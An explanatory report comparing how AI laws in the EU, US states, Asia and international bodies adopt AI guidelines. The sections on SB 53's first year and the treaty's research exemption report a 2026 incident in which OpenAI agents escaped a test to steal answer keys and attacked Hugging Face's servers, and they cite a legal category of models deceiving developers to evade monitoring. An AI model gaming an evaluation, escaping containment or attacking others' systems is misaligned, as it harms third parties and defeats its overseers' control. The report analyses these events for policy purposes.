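National legislators have borrowed definitions and ideas from the international guidelines but wrote most of the binding duties themselves. No major AI law simply requires developers to follow the OECD AI Principles, UNESCO's Recommendation or the G7 Code. The table lists five techniques governments have used instead, each with an example in force.

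| Technique | Example | Key wording | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | A system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | The OECD's definition helps decide which products the law covers |
| Presumption of conformity | EU AI Act, Article 40 | Systems that meet harmonised standards "shall be presumed to be in conformity" | Following the standard counts as obeying the law until someone shows otherwise |
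| Disclosure | California's SB 53 | "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | A large developer must publish how it approaches using them |
| Safe harbour | Texas's HB 149 | "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" | A firm that follows one can escape liability for a violation it finds itself |
| Purchasing | US Executive Order 14319 | Agencies shall "procure only those LLMs developed in accordance with" two principles | A developer that does not comply can lose federal customers |

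### Copying a definition

The EU took the central clause of its definition of an AI system word for word from the OECD's 2023 text. According to the AI Act's preamble, the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI". California borrowed much the same wording for SB 53, its 2025 law on the most capable models, in which a model can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

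A company that sells in both places can therefore use much the same test to decide whether its product is AI, but its duties will differ. The EU's Act classes software that ranks job applicants as a high-risk system. SB 53 does not regulate such software, because its duties apply only to developers of very large general-purpose models.

A copied definition does not change with the original, so if the OECD revised its text again, the EU would have to amend the Act to match. California has partly planned for this problem. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers, taking account of "widely accepted national and international standards". The legislature would still have to make the change.

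### Presumption of conformity and the EU's Code of Practice

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and the EU lists in its Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that meets one has a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats it as compliant until someone shows otherwise. For example, if a developer of hiring software follows a harmonised standard on risk management, an authority that doubts the product has to find a specific fault with it. Without the standard, the developer would have to justify its whole method.

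The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption unless the EU adopts that standard and lists it. The system depends on the standards being ready. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that when the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, it made the delay conditional on the readiness of standards and of the bodies that assess products.

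For general-purpose models, the EU has used a code of practice while it waits for standards. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Act requires the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to take "international approaches" into account when encouraging such codes.

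Under Article 53(4), developers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, however, so the AI Office can still ask whether a signatory does what it promised. A developer that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

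The G7's Code and the EU's are both voluntary. A company can reject the G7's without explaining why to anyone, but one that rejects the EU's still has the same legal duties and must convince the Commission that its own method meets them.

### What California makes developers disclose

Most of SB 53's duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the use of national and international standards.

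This is a weak way to enforce the guidelines. The law doesn't name the OECD, UNESCO or the G7, or define "international standards", a phrase that fits technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 better than it fits ethical principles. It also requires only a description, so a developer could probably comply by writing that it had reviewed the available standards and used two of them.

The requirement to "comply with" the framework has more force, because it turns a company's own promises into legal duties. A large developer that breaks its framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). If a company writes that outsiders will test every model for help with biological weapons, California can penalise it for skipping the test, but the state has little to enforce if the company writes only that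 it "may consider" outside testing.

A developer can also legally weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law would therefore not stop developers from retreating from earlier pledges, as Anthropic and others have done, but it would require them to do so publicly.

California's SB 53 fills two gaps that the voluntary system left. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how a large developer follows its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Federal Trade Commission's rule on deception covers only statements likely to affect consumers' choices, but SB 53 has no such limit. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, whereas the G7 asks for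 reports only on new releases. The public can't read these summaries, because the law exempts them from the state's public records rules.

The statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. This definition does not cover fairness, working conditions or environmental impact, which take up much of the OECD and UNESCO texts.

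### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), which took effect in January 2026, includes one. The act bans a few practices, including developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, or with another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework.

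Suppose a company's review finds that one of its teams built a hiring tool to screen out older applicants. The company could use the defence if it followed a recognised framework. If a journalist had found the problem instead, following the framework would not have been enough under this provision. The defence therefore gives companies a reason to look for violations, whereas the threat of punishment alone might discourage them from looking.

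The Texas provision does not list the international frameworks that qualify. ISO/IEC 42001 probably qualifies. The OECD Principles are internationally recognised, but at under two pages they are too short to be much of a risk management framework, and a court might decide that the OECD's due diligence guidance fits better. The provision also does not require a framework to be as strict as NIST's, so a developer could choose a less demanding one and argue afterwards that it was recognised.

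Colorado's 2024 AI law went further. According to Faveri and colleagues, it required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination. As passed, the law offered a defence to firms that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Colorado then postponed the law's start, and in late 2025 a task force was still working on changes.

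California has been more cautious. Its SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state approves auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) quotes the law as treating these audits as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, so a court could count an audit in a developer's favour and still hold it responsible. That seems a better balance, because an organisation can meet a management-system standard and still sell a harmful product. The criteria for approving auditors are due by May 2027, so nobody can yet judge whether the incentive will persuade developers to volunteer.

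SB 53 also lets California designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that opts to follow the federal rule is then "deemed in compliance" with California's, and if it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law. Unlike Texas, California checks that a substitute is strict enough before a company can rely on it.

### Purchasing

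Faveri and colleagues contrast a government's "power of the pen" (its laws and regulations) with its "power of the purse", which includes the conditions it sets as a customer. Purchasing conditions can be quicker to introduce than a law covering the whole industry, and a company that dislikes them can decline the contract.

President Trump's Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, uses this power to require federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Contracts must require the supplier to pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the supplier broke its terms. The order binds agencies and affects developers only through those contracts.

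Both principles come from the United States, not the OECD, although the country has adhered to the OECD Recommendation since 2019. Purchasing rules that require suppliers to follow the OECD Principles or the G7 Code are much harder to find. A government could write either text into its contracts, but it would first have to decide what counts as compliance.

The technique also has limited reach. A developer may supply the government with a specially configured model and leave its consumer product unchanged. A firm that sells nothing to the state has no reason to comply.

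### Risk management, from the OECD to the EU

The OECD asks AI actors, under its accountability principle, to manage risk systematically in every phase of a system's life. The EU's AI Act applies the same idea through different duties for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, and for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

| | OECD accountability principle | AI Act: high-risk systems | AI Act: models with systemic risk |
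|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | "AI actors", according to their roles | The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name | The provider of the model |
| Content | A systematic approach to managing risk | A documented risk management system, with tests before sale | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| Deadline | None | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
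| Authority | None | Mainly national regulators | The EU AI Office |
| Maximum fine | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher | The same |

The additions settle some questions that the OECD left open. If a bank assesses loan applicants with software made by another firm, that firm must run the risk management system and test the software. The bank must follow the instructions and assign trained people to oversee its use.

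The EU left open how much risk is too much. Under Article 9, a provider must test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the provider chooses thresholds that are "appropriate" to the product's purpose. The remaining risk must be "acceptable". These words are almost as flexible as the OECD's, but under the EU law a regulator can demand the documents, disagree with the provider's judgement and impose a fine.

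The match between the two texts doesn't prove that the EU took the duty from the OECD. Giardini and Fritz record that the OECD moved risk management into the accountability principle only in May 2024, three years after the Commission proposed Article 9. The OECD's 2019 version already contained the idea under a different principle, but European product law, which had long required manufacturers of medical devices and other goods to manage risk, is at least as likely a source. The definition of an AI system is much stronger evidence of copying, because the wording is the same and the preamble gives the reason for it.

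### What the EU has enforced so far

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for testing, order changes and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives the maximum fine for these developers as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation would matter far less to such a company. The Commission can also restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, which might worry a developer more than the fine.

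The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers in reserve. It began these talks in the year when developers had legal duties but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The first formal requests for information followed quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, and saw the supervisors' earlier, more co-operative approach first-hand. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, instead dates the requests to 1 September and reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. The AI Office does not appear to have fined a developer yet.

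The AI Office may not have enough people to do much more. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, or about one for each company that received a request. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Testing the models of 30 companies would take much more work than sending those companies letters.

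The EU has also opened routes for complaints, which the international guidelines lack. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes three: one for the public, one for companies that build products on other firms' models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The same article reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. He complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post about an incident OpenAI confirmed in July, in which two of its models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

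A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus has postponed much of the rest of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Someone wrongly rejected by a credit-scoring system will therefore wait until at least the end of 2027 for the Act's main protections. National regulators are not ready either. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

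Other rules still took effect in 2026. From 2 December, the same package banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Since August, developers of systems that generate images, sound or text have had to mark the output so that software can detect it, though systems already on the market had until December to comply. The G7 Code recommends something similar "where technically feasible". The EU kept nearly the same qualifier, since the marking has to be effective only "as far as this is technically feasible", but a regulator can now check a developer's claim that marking is not feasible.

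Regulators have sometimes been able to act against developers sooner under older laws. In January 2026, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, to open an investigation into X over sexual images made with its AI tool Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### SB 53's first year

The Hugging Face attack was also the first serious test of SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. About 1,200 agents found a message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face's servers.

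SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
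- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Nobody is reported to have been hurt, which rules out the kinds that require death or injury. Whether the last kind applies is arguable. The agents were taking a test designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception, and lawyers could disagree about whether the agents' actions counted as deceiving OpenAI. LawAI, a research institute, thinks the answer is "far from clear" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

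The result shows a weakness in defining incidents by the harm they cause. A regulator would want to be warned when a model breaks out of a test and attacks another company, but California law let the developer decide whether to report it. OpenAI did disclose the attack, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts days later. In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

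Governor Gavin Newsom responded on 18 September with an executive order. Moses reports that the order required state agencies to draft recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Two months later, Newsom announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). No California law currently sets a safety level that a model must reach before release.

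*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, defends the law's starting point. It argues that governments may fix bad rules in place if they act early, but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and requires them to produce evidence, which the state can check and use to write better rules. The report also concedes that California needs stronger evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives companies' reports, so they are not detached observers.

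The argument holds only if the evidence reaches people who can use it. California's first annual summary of incidents, with the data anonymised and combined, is due from January 2027. It will contain very little if few events meet the threshold. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public so far.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three state laws are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

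New York's law gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a shorter deadline than California's. The shorter deadline is of little use, however, if an event like the Hugging Face attack doesn't count as an incident. Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's most important addition is an annual independent audit, required from 2028. California and New York let developers assess themselves, so Illinois will be the first of the three to make an outsider check whether a company follows its own framework.

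*Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The consensus is more about method than content, since a developer can satisfy these laws with a framework that barely mentions the OECD Principles. The federal government opposes this kind of state regulation.

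Congress has not passed a comparable law, and its members disagree about whether federal rules should add to the states' rules or replace them. Under the Frontier Act, a House bill, licensed organisations would assess the very largest developers. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft called the Great American AI Act would set a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models. If passed as written, the draft could displace much of the regulation in California, New York and Illinois.

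### South Korea, Japan and China

The three countries have treated the international guidelines very differently, although all three helped to shape or endorse at least one of the texts.

| Country | Main law | Use of international guidelines | Consequence for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Copies the OECD's definition in substance; leaves ethics principles to the Korean government | Small fines, after a grace period |
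| Japan | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 | Refers to international norms as the basis for national guidelines | No fines |
| China | Several regulations, including the 2023 rules on generative AI | Replaces them with domestic values and ethics rules | Developers may be unable to offer a service lawfully |

South Korea's AI law closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system, including its references to autonomy, adaptiveness, and effects on real and virtual environments. The law also requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, which is close to the OECD's accountability principle. But it does not make the OECD Principles binding. It allows the government to issue its own ethics principles and companies to set up their own ethics committees.

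Korea's maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A developer that ignores its safety duties can be fined only if it also disobeys a corrective order. A large company would hardly notice the fine, though it might care about a public order from the regulator.

Japan comes closest to citing the international guidelines in a statute. Article 13 of its AI Promotion Act requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with the spirit of international norms, but does not name those norms. The government's separate 2024 *AI Guidelines for Business* include the G7's Hiroshima principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. Their inclusion is unsurprising, since Japan led the Hiroshima Process.

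Japanese companies have a general duty to co-operate with government policy on AI, and officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice. In effect, the law gives soft law a statutory basis without making it binding. It contains no fines and relies instead on companies' concern for their reputation and their relationship with the government.

China has relied on domestic rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", prevent discrimination and improve transparency. The last two requirements are consistent with the OECD Principles, but the measures do not present them as international commitments. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Separate 2023 rules on ethics review require organisations doing sensitive AI research to set up ethics committees. Outside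 experts must also review some projects, such as highly autonomous systems that affect safety or health.

China has also been more willing than the OECD, the G7 or the EU to set a numerical pass mark. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee published requirements that a provider test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and that at least 90% of the answers be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. The international guidelines lack such thresholds, which an examiner can check quickly. The tests measure conformity with Chinese rules on content as well as safety. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown could do well on them, even though the OECD's principle on human rights calls for developers to respect freedom of expression.

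## Are governments held to what they signed, and would a treaty change that?

Governments that endorse AI guidelines mostly report on their own progress, and none faces a penalty for failing to follow them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but the treaty is not yet in force. It would bind governments more firmly than the existing guidelines do, but it might change little for developers because each state can choose how to apply it to private companies.

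### How the OECD reviews its Adherents

The OECD's Digital Policy Committee must report to the OECD Council on how Adherents are implementing the Recommendation on AI. The current text requires a report by May 2029, five years after the revision, and at least every ten years after that. ChatGPT appeared three and a half years after the OECD adopted the original Recommendation, so several generations of the technology could easily pass between reports ten years apart.

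The committee consists of government representatives, so governments are in effect reviewing themselves. Its 2024 report concluded that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that the text remained "fully relevant". That conclusion covers the Adherents as a group, so it doesn't help a citizen judge a particular government. An earlier OECD stocktake gives examples of policies for each of the ten principles and recommendations, drawn from what governments had reported by May 2023. These examples can give officials ideas, but governments have little reason to report what they have failed to do. In finance, by contrast, countries examine one another's rules and publish the results.

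The Recommendation also encourages governments to develop comparable indicators of progress. As part of this work, the OECD.AI Index compares how countries put the Recommendation into practice. Such comparisons could embarrass a government that has done nothing, but a country could make good progress on research, skills and infrastructure without requiring anything of developers.

### UNESCO's readiness assessments

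UNESCO's constitution requires member states to report on what they have done about its recommendations, and reports on the one on AI are normally due every four years. States have no duty to follow the recommendation itself, so a government that has done very little can meet the requirement by reporting that.

UNESCO also offers countries a Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire about their laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. By 2025 it was working with more than 60 countries on these assessments, but fewer had completed one.

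India published its assessment in February 2026. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* reports that the work took 18 months and involved more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, with expert interviews and consultations in several cities. The assessment found that India has about 16% of the world's AI talent and has filed more than 86,000 AI patents since 2010. It also found gaps and recommended stronger legal frameworks, better co-ordination between national and regional authorities, and measures to stop AI from increasing inequality.

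These findings could help Indian legislators, but they do not show whether any Indian developer follows UNESCO's principles. The number of patents does not measure ethics. The assessment can record that India needs stronger AI laws, for example, but not whether a company in Bengaluru sells a hiring tool that discriminates against women.

The assessment was not independent of the government either, because UNESCO produced it with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* also names the law firm Ikigai Law as an implementing partner. A government that helps to write its own assessment may be more willing to act on it, but can also soften the criticism.

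UNESCO's method covers countries that the OECD's reviews do not. Neither India nor Bangladesh has adhered to the OECD Recommendation. Bangladesh's assessment under UNESCO's method appeared in November 2025 (UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025)).

### An outside index of countries

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the American campaign group that wants the G7's principles to become law, publishes the *AI and Democratic Values Index*, which covers about 80 countries and does not depend on governments' co-operation. Researchers answer the same questions about each country, such as whether it has endorsed the OECD Principles, whether it is implementing them, whether the public can take part in making AI policy, and whether people have a legal right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision.

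The index usefully separates endorsing from implementing, so a government can get credit for signing and still lose marks for doing nothing afterwards. However, CAIDP chose the questions to reflect its own view of good policy. A government that prefers to apply existing laws to AI could reasonably object to losing marks for having no special AI regulator. The index also measures countries, so a high score for Canada or Japan is not evidence about any company based there.

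### What the Council of Europe's treaty requires

The treaty, called the Framework Convention on AI for short, is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its definition of an AI system is almost exactly the OECD's (Council of Europe, 2024). Its principles are also familiar: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation.

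The main difference is that the treaty uses "shall" for states' duties, while the OECD and UNESCO mostly use "should". Many of those duties are still loosely worded, as the table shows.

| Subject | What a state must do | What limits the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Remedies (Article 14) | Make sure that people get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to an authority | Applies only where the state's international obligations already require a remedy |
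| Contact with AI (Article 15) | "Seek to ensure" that people know they are dealing with an AI system | "As appropriate for the context" |
| Risk management (Article 16) | Adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, with monitoring and documentation | Tests before first use only "where appropriate" |
| Bans (Article 16) | Assess whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium | The state decides which uses are incompatible with human rights |
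| Oversight (Article 26) | Set up or designate an independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance | The state chooses the body |

Someone refused a loan by an AI system would gain more from Article 14 than from the G7 Code, which has no provision on remedy. The state would have to make sure that the bank's system was documented, that the applicant received enough information to challenge the refusal, and that some authority would hear the complaint. These duties would apply only if the refusal affected a human right, such as freedom from discrimination, and the state had decided to apply the article to private banks.

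### The choice over private companies

States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time. Offering this choice was a compromise, as the United States had pressed during the negotiations for states to be free to leave private companies out.

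The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) lists three declarations. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not name. The European Union will apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act, and adds that other EU laws may contribute.

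The EU's declaration means that its membership of the treaty gives developers no duties beyond those in EU law. It also means that delays to the AI Act, such as the postponement of its rules on high-risk systems, affect the treaty.

European Commission (2025) describes the clause as a choice between applying the treaty's obligations and taking other measures. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the clause as unclear, and warns that this is especially serious because private companies play such a large part in developing AI. The criticism is fair, because a government might argue, for example, that encouraging companies to follow the G7 Code is an appropriate measure. Other states could disagree, but the treaty provides no court to settle the matter.

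Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's treatment of public authorities and private companies to the setting in which states negotiated it. The Council of Europe's human rights treaties have traditionally governed what states do to people. A treaty from that tradition is a more natural way to control a police force that uses facial recognition than to control the company that trained the model.

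### Security, defence and research

A state does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. Opinio Juris calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that, according to the treaty's official explanatory report, it applies whatever type of body carries out the activity. A private developer that builds a surveillance system for an intelligence agency could therefore fall outside the treaty, as the agency would.

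"Blanket" is a little too strong, because such activities must still comply with international human rights law. A European who believed that an intelligence agency had used AI to spy on them unlawfully could rely on the older European Convention on Human Rights, but would not benefit from the new treaty's rules on documentation, risk assessment and oversight.

The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately at the United Nations for years and are still working towards a binding agreement.

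The treaty also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption matters for the most capable models because some of the risks arise before release. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, causing damage that did not depend on a product release. Whether such a test could interfere with human rights would probably depend on what the models could reach, such as users' personal data.

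### HUDERIA, the treaty's optional risk assessment

The treaty requires states to have measures for assessing risk but does not prescribe a method. The Council of Europe has published one, called HUDERIA, which public bodies and companies can both use. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four elements:

1. **Context-based risk analysis:** describe the system, look for features that make harm more likely, and decide how much further assessment it needs.
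2. **Stakeholder engagement:** consult the people whom the system may affect.
3. **Risk and impact assessment:** examine each possible harm in more detail.
4. **Mitigation plan:** decide how to prevent or repair the harm, and when to review the decision.

Suppose a welfare office wants software to flag benefit claims for investigation. The team would first ask whether AI is suitable. It might then find that the training data come from a period when investigators targeted immigrants, which is a warning sign even before anyone tests the software. For each possible harm, such as wrongly stopping a family's payments, the team would consider how serious and how likely it is, how many people it would affect, and whether anyone could reverse it. Claimants might tell the team something its data do not show, such as that a payment stopped for two weeks can lead to eviction.

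HUDERIA resembles UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment and shares the weakness that no outsider has to check the result. It is also optional, so a state can meet its obligations with a different method or adapt parts of this one. The Council of Europe describes it as guidance that has no legal effect and is not meant to help interpret the treaty. The Council's ministers approved the general method in February 2025 and the detailed resources for risk analysis a year later, but some of the supporting material was still unfinished when the combined edition came out in April 2026.

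### Who would check the parties

States that join the treaty meet in a Conference of the Parties. Each state must submit its own report to the Conference within two years of joining, which is much sooner than the OECD requires, and periodically after that. The report must explain how the state applies the treaty to public authorities and private companies. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty, and help settle disputes.

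It cannot fine a state or order it to change its laws. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they must negotiate or find some other peaceful solution. Individuals cannot bring a case under the treaty to the European Court of Human Rights, which rules only on the older human rights convention.

The independent oversight bodies that each state must set up could matter more than the Conference, because a national regulator with enough staff can demand documents and investigate complaints all year round. But the treaty sets no minimum budget or list of powers for them, and the slow start of national regulators under the EU's AI Act suggests this is a real weakness.

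### Who has signed, and why the treaty is not in force

The treaty had 21 signatories by its second anniversary in September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Fifteen are Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine. The others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

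A government that signs a treaty shows that it intends to consider joining. It becomes bound only when it ratifies, which often requires a vote in parliament. The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). On 23 October it was still the only signatory to have ratified.

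To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty then enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after the October count, it could not have entered into force before February 2027, so websites that describe it as already in force are wrong.

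The Council of Europe claims in a promotional leaflet that the treaty's signatories include "all G7 members". That is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, which have not signed separately. The claim also covers only signatures, and no G7 country has ratified the treaty in its own right.

China has not signed the treaty and is not eligible to. Only the Council's member states, the EU and the other states that took part in the negotiations can sign. Any other country, including China, India and nearly all of Africa, can join only by invitation once the treaty is in force, and every existing party must agree to the invitation.

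### What the United Nations has added

The UN's AI bodies include far more countries but create fewer obligations. On 6 October 2026, the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI and human rights. Such resolutions are not binding. The resolution confirms that international law applies to the design, development and use of AI, as the law professor Yuval Shany explains in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. Under the resolution, states should consider human rights when they write their own rules and act against harmful effects. Its preamble calls for states and businesses to carry out human rights due diligence and impact assessments.

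Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it "falls short in several ways". It is more modest than what the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for a month earlier, which included independent verification and common safety limits (Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026)). The Council adopted the resolution without a vote, but this is weak evidence of worldwide agreement, because only 13 states co-sponsored it and the United States had stopped taking part in the Council in 2025.

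The UN also has a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the panel's preliminary report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. The panel can tell governments what is going wrong, but it has no right to inspect a developer or judge whether a state has kept its promises.

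At the same meeting, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced an AI Child Safety Pledge and an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, among other projects. The environmental initiative covers a subject on which the OECD and the G7 ask very little of companies. But like the older guidelines, it will be voluntary for companies unless states write its requirements into law.

Hickok and colleagues see a "growing international convergence" around AI governance based on human rights. They work for CAIDP, which proposed an international panel to the UN and says its proposal influenced the result, so they have some reason to be optimistic. The panel has broad support. When the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two against. But one of the two was the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

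### The United States and the Manchester Compact

The United States has joined voluntary agreements more readily than binding ones. It adhered to the OECD Recommendation in 2019 and supported the G7 Code in 2023. President Biden's administration signed the Council of Europe's treaty in September 2024, but the United States has not ratified it, which would normally require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. At the UN in September 2025, President Trump's administration rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

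The Trump administration also announced in July 2025 that the United States would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. This will end the country's duty to report to UNESCO, but it may make little difference to American developers. UNESCO's Recommendation has never bound them, and the United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted it. The bigger effect is probably a loss of influence, since American officials will have no vote if UNESCO revises the text.

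Even if the Senate approved the Council of Europe's treaty, a clause for federal countries would let the United States limit its obligations in areas under state authority. The federal government would then only have to inform the states of the relevant provisions and encourage them to act. This exception could matter a good deal because California, New York and Illinois have passed the most important American laws on advanced AI.

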